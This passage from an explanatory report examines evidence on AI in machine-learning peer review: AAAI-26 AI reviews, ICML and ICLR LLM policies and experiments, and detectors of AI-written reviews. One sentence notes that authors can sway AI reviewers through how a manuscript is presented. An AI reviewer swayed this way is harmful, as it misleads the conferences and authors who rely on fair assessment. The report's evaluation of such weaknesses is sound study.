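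In the 320 usable written comments, respondents most often praised the AI reviews for turning criticism into practical advice. Their most common complaint was that the reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. They also complained about the reviews' length, misreadings and shallow understanding of particular subfields.

These answers are impressions that nobody checked against the papers. A committee member who had not read the appendix could sincerely agree that a review "accurately identified technical errors" even if it falsely claimed that LeafSort has no ablation.

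### How far to trust the survey

Participation was voluntary, and Biswas and colleagues warn of self-selection. Authors submitted 575 responses about the 22,977 AI reviews, so they rated at most 2.5% of them. Those who responded may have had stronger opinions, positive or negative, than those who didn't.

The mix of respondents also differed, with authors supplying 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors judge every review more harshly than committee members do, this alone would lower the average for human reviews. If authors gave every review 0 and committee members gave every review 1, AI reviews would come out 0.37 ahead even if the reviews were equally good. Biswas and colleagues compared the two groups separately and found that both preferred AI reviews overall, authors more strongly. The mix therefore can't explain the whole preference,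 but it may have changed its size.

The survey was not blind either. Every AI review was labeled as AI-written, so respondents' general opinion of AI could have affected their ratings. A fairer test would hide each review's source, as in the cardiology comparison that King and Worthington cite, though an LLM's style might still reveal it.

Authors may also have resented human reviewers because their scores could lead to rejection, whereas the AI reviews gave no scores. However, authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough, so disappointment over a rejection can't be the only cause of the higher ratings.

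Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the pilot provides no information about reviewers' own use of AI. Some respondents may therefore have been comparing the official AI review with one that a human reviewer had partly generated with AI.

Verma's own study suggests that AAAI was wise to leave out scores. Six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 language-processing conference that accepted fewer than 25% of its submissions. Four models accepted nearly all of the manuscripts, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. Authors can also sway some AI reviewers through a manuscript's presentation instead of its content, and *Beyond Imitation* confirmed in October 2026 tests that automated reviewers can still be manipulated.

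Every paper in full review received an AI review, so the organisers had no comparison group and could not measure whether the reviews changed decisions. AAAI has kept AI reviews for its 2027 conference, where each main-track paper gets two reviews in the first phase, plus one AI review that does not count toward the decision.

### Feedback to authors before ICML 2026

Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave authors feedback on about 4,500 papers between January 14 and 26, 2026, before the January 28 submission deadline.

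Jayaram and colleagues surveyed the authors and received 869 responses, covering about 19% of the papers if each response concerned a different one. Of the respondents, 73.3% found the feedback "very" or "mostly" helpful, and 92.1% said they would use the tool again. Among those whose papers included experiments, 31% said the feedback had prompted them to run new experiments. Among those whose papers included theory, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

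The last two figures are stronger evidence than a helpfulness rating because they describe what authors did. But the authors reported them themselves, and a new experiment may answer a routine request without correcting anything. A theory gap may be a missing step in a sound proof or a false theorem, and the survey results don't show which. Jayaram and colleagues, who include the tool's developers and the conference's program chairs, did not publish a comparison of the papers before and after the feedback.

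Such a check would be possible because authors had at most two weeks to make changes. Independent experts could compare the two versions of a sample of papers and count the errors authors removed and the correct passages they changed because of a false criticism.

### Feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025

ICLR 2025 used an LLM to criticise the reviews instead of the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that made several calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5 to find vague comments, questions that the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It suggested improvements privately to the reviewer, who could ignore them, and did not suggest new criticisms of the submission.

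The researchers randomly chose which of the 44,831 reviews would be eligible for feedback, so they could measure its effect. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions from the program, compared with 9.4% of ineligible reviews. Claude classified 12,222 suggestions, about 18% of the total, as taken up by reviewers.

Reviewers who revised their reviews added an average of 80 words, but they were a self-selected group. Feedback added an average of only 14 words across all eligible reviews. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which and preferred the revised one 89 times. But this sample favoured the tool because it included only reviews whose writers had accepted more than 60% of the suggestions.

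Feedback also led to slightly longer discussions between authors and reviewers. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one eligible review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

The program was a limited check on false criticism because it rarely pointed out misunderstandings. Thakkar and colleagues had told it to do so only when it was certain and could quote the paper. In one case, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, and the program pointed to a table that appeared to contain the answer. The reviewer then replaced the question with a request for a new experiment, using Llama 3 and another dataset.

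Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) later surveyed and interviewed reviewers about how they perceived the tool after using it. The reviewers' concerns included fairness and accountability. Neither study measured whether the revised reviews were more accurate or identified more errors in the papers.

### Rules on LLM use

Conferences also set rules for reviewers' own use of LLMs. ICML banned it in 2025. In 2026, ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it, while NeurIPS told reviewers not to share submissions with LLMs that the conference had not approved.

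ICML 2026 had two policies on LLM use in reviewing. The conservative one banned it entirely. The permissive one let reviewers use LLMs to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, suggest criticisms or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and reviewers could state a preference.

The organisers enforced the ban with specially marked copies of the papers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) reports that this identified 795 reviews that broke the ban, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. The conference requires many authors to review in return for submitting, and it rejected 497 papers because of these violations.

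The check caught only the most careless use. It flagged 1.5% of reviews under the ban and 2.9% under the permissive policy. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used an LLM. The check could not have detected many of those uses, such as reading about related work.

### The ICML 2026 experiment

The two policies also made a randomised experiment possible, which Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. The organisers randomly assigned 10% of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy to the conservative policy and left the rest under the permissive one. The table compares the two groups.

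| Outcome | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in review length is clearly more than chance. Area chairs also rated reviews under the permissive policy 0.08 higher on a scale from -2.5 to 2.5, but about half of that difference disappeared after adjustment for length. In a second comparison, the researchers randomly assigned willing reviewers to one policy or the other and compared reviews of the same paper. Scores differed by 0.002 points on average, and the quality ratings did not differ measurably.

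These results measure the effect of a rule that many reviewers broke. Among the survey's 1,486 respondents, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The true rates may be higher, because the survey excluded reviewers the conference had caught.

How much we can conclude from the near-zero effect depends on how much LLM use differed between the groups. Pangram, a commercial detector, classified 48.2% of a sample of reviews by the randomly assigned conservative reviewers as human-written, compared with 35.4% for the permissive ones. If that 13-point gap reflects the real difference in use, an LLM effect of half a point on scores would make the groups differ by only about 0.06, too little for the second comparison to detect. By reviewers' own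 accounts, the gap was 69 points, and with a gap that large, a half-point effect would have been obvious.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the quality of LLM criticism, because both policies forbade reviewers to take their criticisms from an LLM. A conference could reasonably conclude that letting reviewers use LLMs for reading and polishing did not change which papers got in, but not that official AI reviews would have no effect.

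Reviewers' impressions were much more positive than the measurements. Of those who used an LLM, 76.2% said it improved their reviews and 76.3% said it saved time. Kim and colleagues caution that people can overestimate the benefits of AI. The survey and the experiment don't strictly conflict, because the experiment compared policies and the survey asked individual users. But area chairs saw little of the improvement that reviewers reported.

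The survey also asked whether ICML should try clearly labelled AI reviews like those at AAAI-26. Of the 1,457 people who answered, 31.7% wanted them as an option for authors, 22.2% wanted them for every paper, and 29.9% opposed them.

### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment to observe how reviewers use an LLM. Joydeep Biswas, first author on the AAAI-26 report, leads it. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign a participating reviewer to one of three conditions: no LLM, an LLM with minimal guidance, or one with more structured guidance. The LLM is built into the conference's reviewing website, which records every exchange, so the researchers do not have to rely on what reviewers remember or admit.

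Whether a reviewer gets assistance varies by paper, so the researchers can compare each reviewer's assisted and unassisted reviews. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which were assisted, though their ratings may still favour longer reviews, as they did at ICML. Participation is voluntary for reviewers and authors, so the results may not apply to the whole conference. The organisers do not appear to have published results by early December 2026.

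### How many reviews did LLMs write?

ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can estimate how many were written entirely by an LLM. The best-known estimate comes from Pangram, which sells the detector it used. In November 2025, Emi (2025) reported in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that Pangram's EditLens model had classified 15,899 ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews.

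Emi also ran the model on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and it classified none of them as fully AI-generated. This is good evidence that the model rarely mistakes purely human text for LLM text, but weaker evidence about how it classifies reviews that a person wrote and an LLM then rewrote, which hardly existed in 2022.

*Sem-Detect* (2026), a rival detector that also considers the content of a review, gave a very different answer for about 600 ICLR 2026 papers:

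| Classification | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Written by a person and refined by an LLM | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

Nobody knows how much of each review an LLM actually wrote, so the comparison can't show which detector is right. Both found LLM involvement in more than half of the reviews, and they differ mainly on how often the LLM did all the writing. The 21% is therefore better treated as one vendor's estimate than as a count, although Baumann and colleagues checked Pangram's labels before using them in their own study.

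ICLR has not published a figure of its own. It asked area chairs to consider flags from its two detectors when judging review quality. A flag alone did not lead to a penalty, because the organisers did not want to punish reviewers whose judgments were sound and who had used an LLM only for the writing.

Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and interpreted this as evidence that reviewers delegated their judgment. The pattern fits Verma's finding that the models were lenient, but reviewers who rely on LLMs might have given higher scores even without them. The ICML experiment avoided this problem by assigning the policies at random. It found no difference in scores, but its rules forbade reviewers from delegating their judgment.

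### Did anyone count the errors caught?

The AAAI-26 team tested error detection on SPECS, whose errors were planted in published papers, not on the submissions it reviewed. The ICML survey comes closest to a count of errors in real submissions. Authors reported theory gaps in that survey, but nobody outside the author teams confirmed those gaps.

Two other projects may provide better evidence, but the sources describing them give no results. According to Kim and colleagues, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has used LLMs to detect flaws during review. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a study at a major language-processing conference that compares the usefulness and factual accuracy of AI reviews.

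AAAI may already have the data for a first count. Authors whose papers reached the second phase could respond to both the AI and human reviews, and some responses presumably concede a mistake or refute a criticism. Experts could check a sample of these responses against the papers and record which errors only the AI review raised. A concession alone would not be enough to confirm an error, because authors awaiting a decision have an incentive to agree with their reviewers.

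Any such count would also need a human comparison. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. Such tests of the field's own reviewers are rare. If one in 79 is typical, an AI review could miss most serious errors and still catch some that would otherwise be published.
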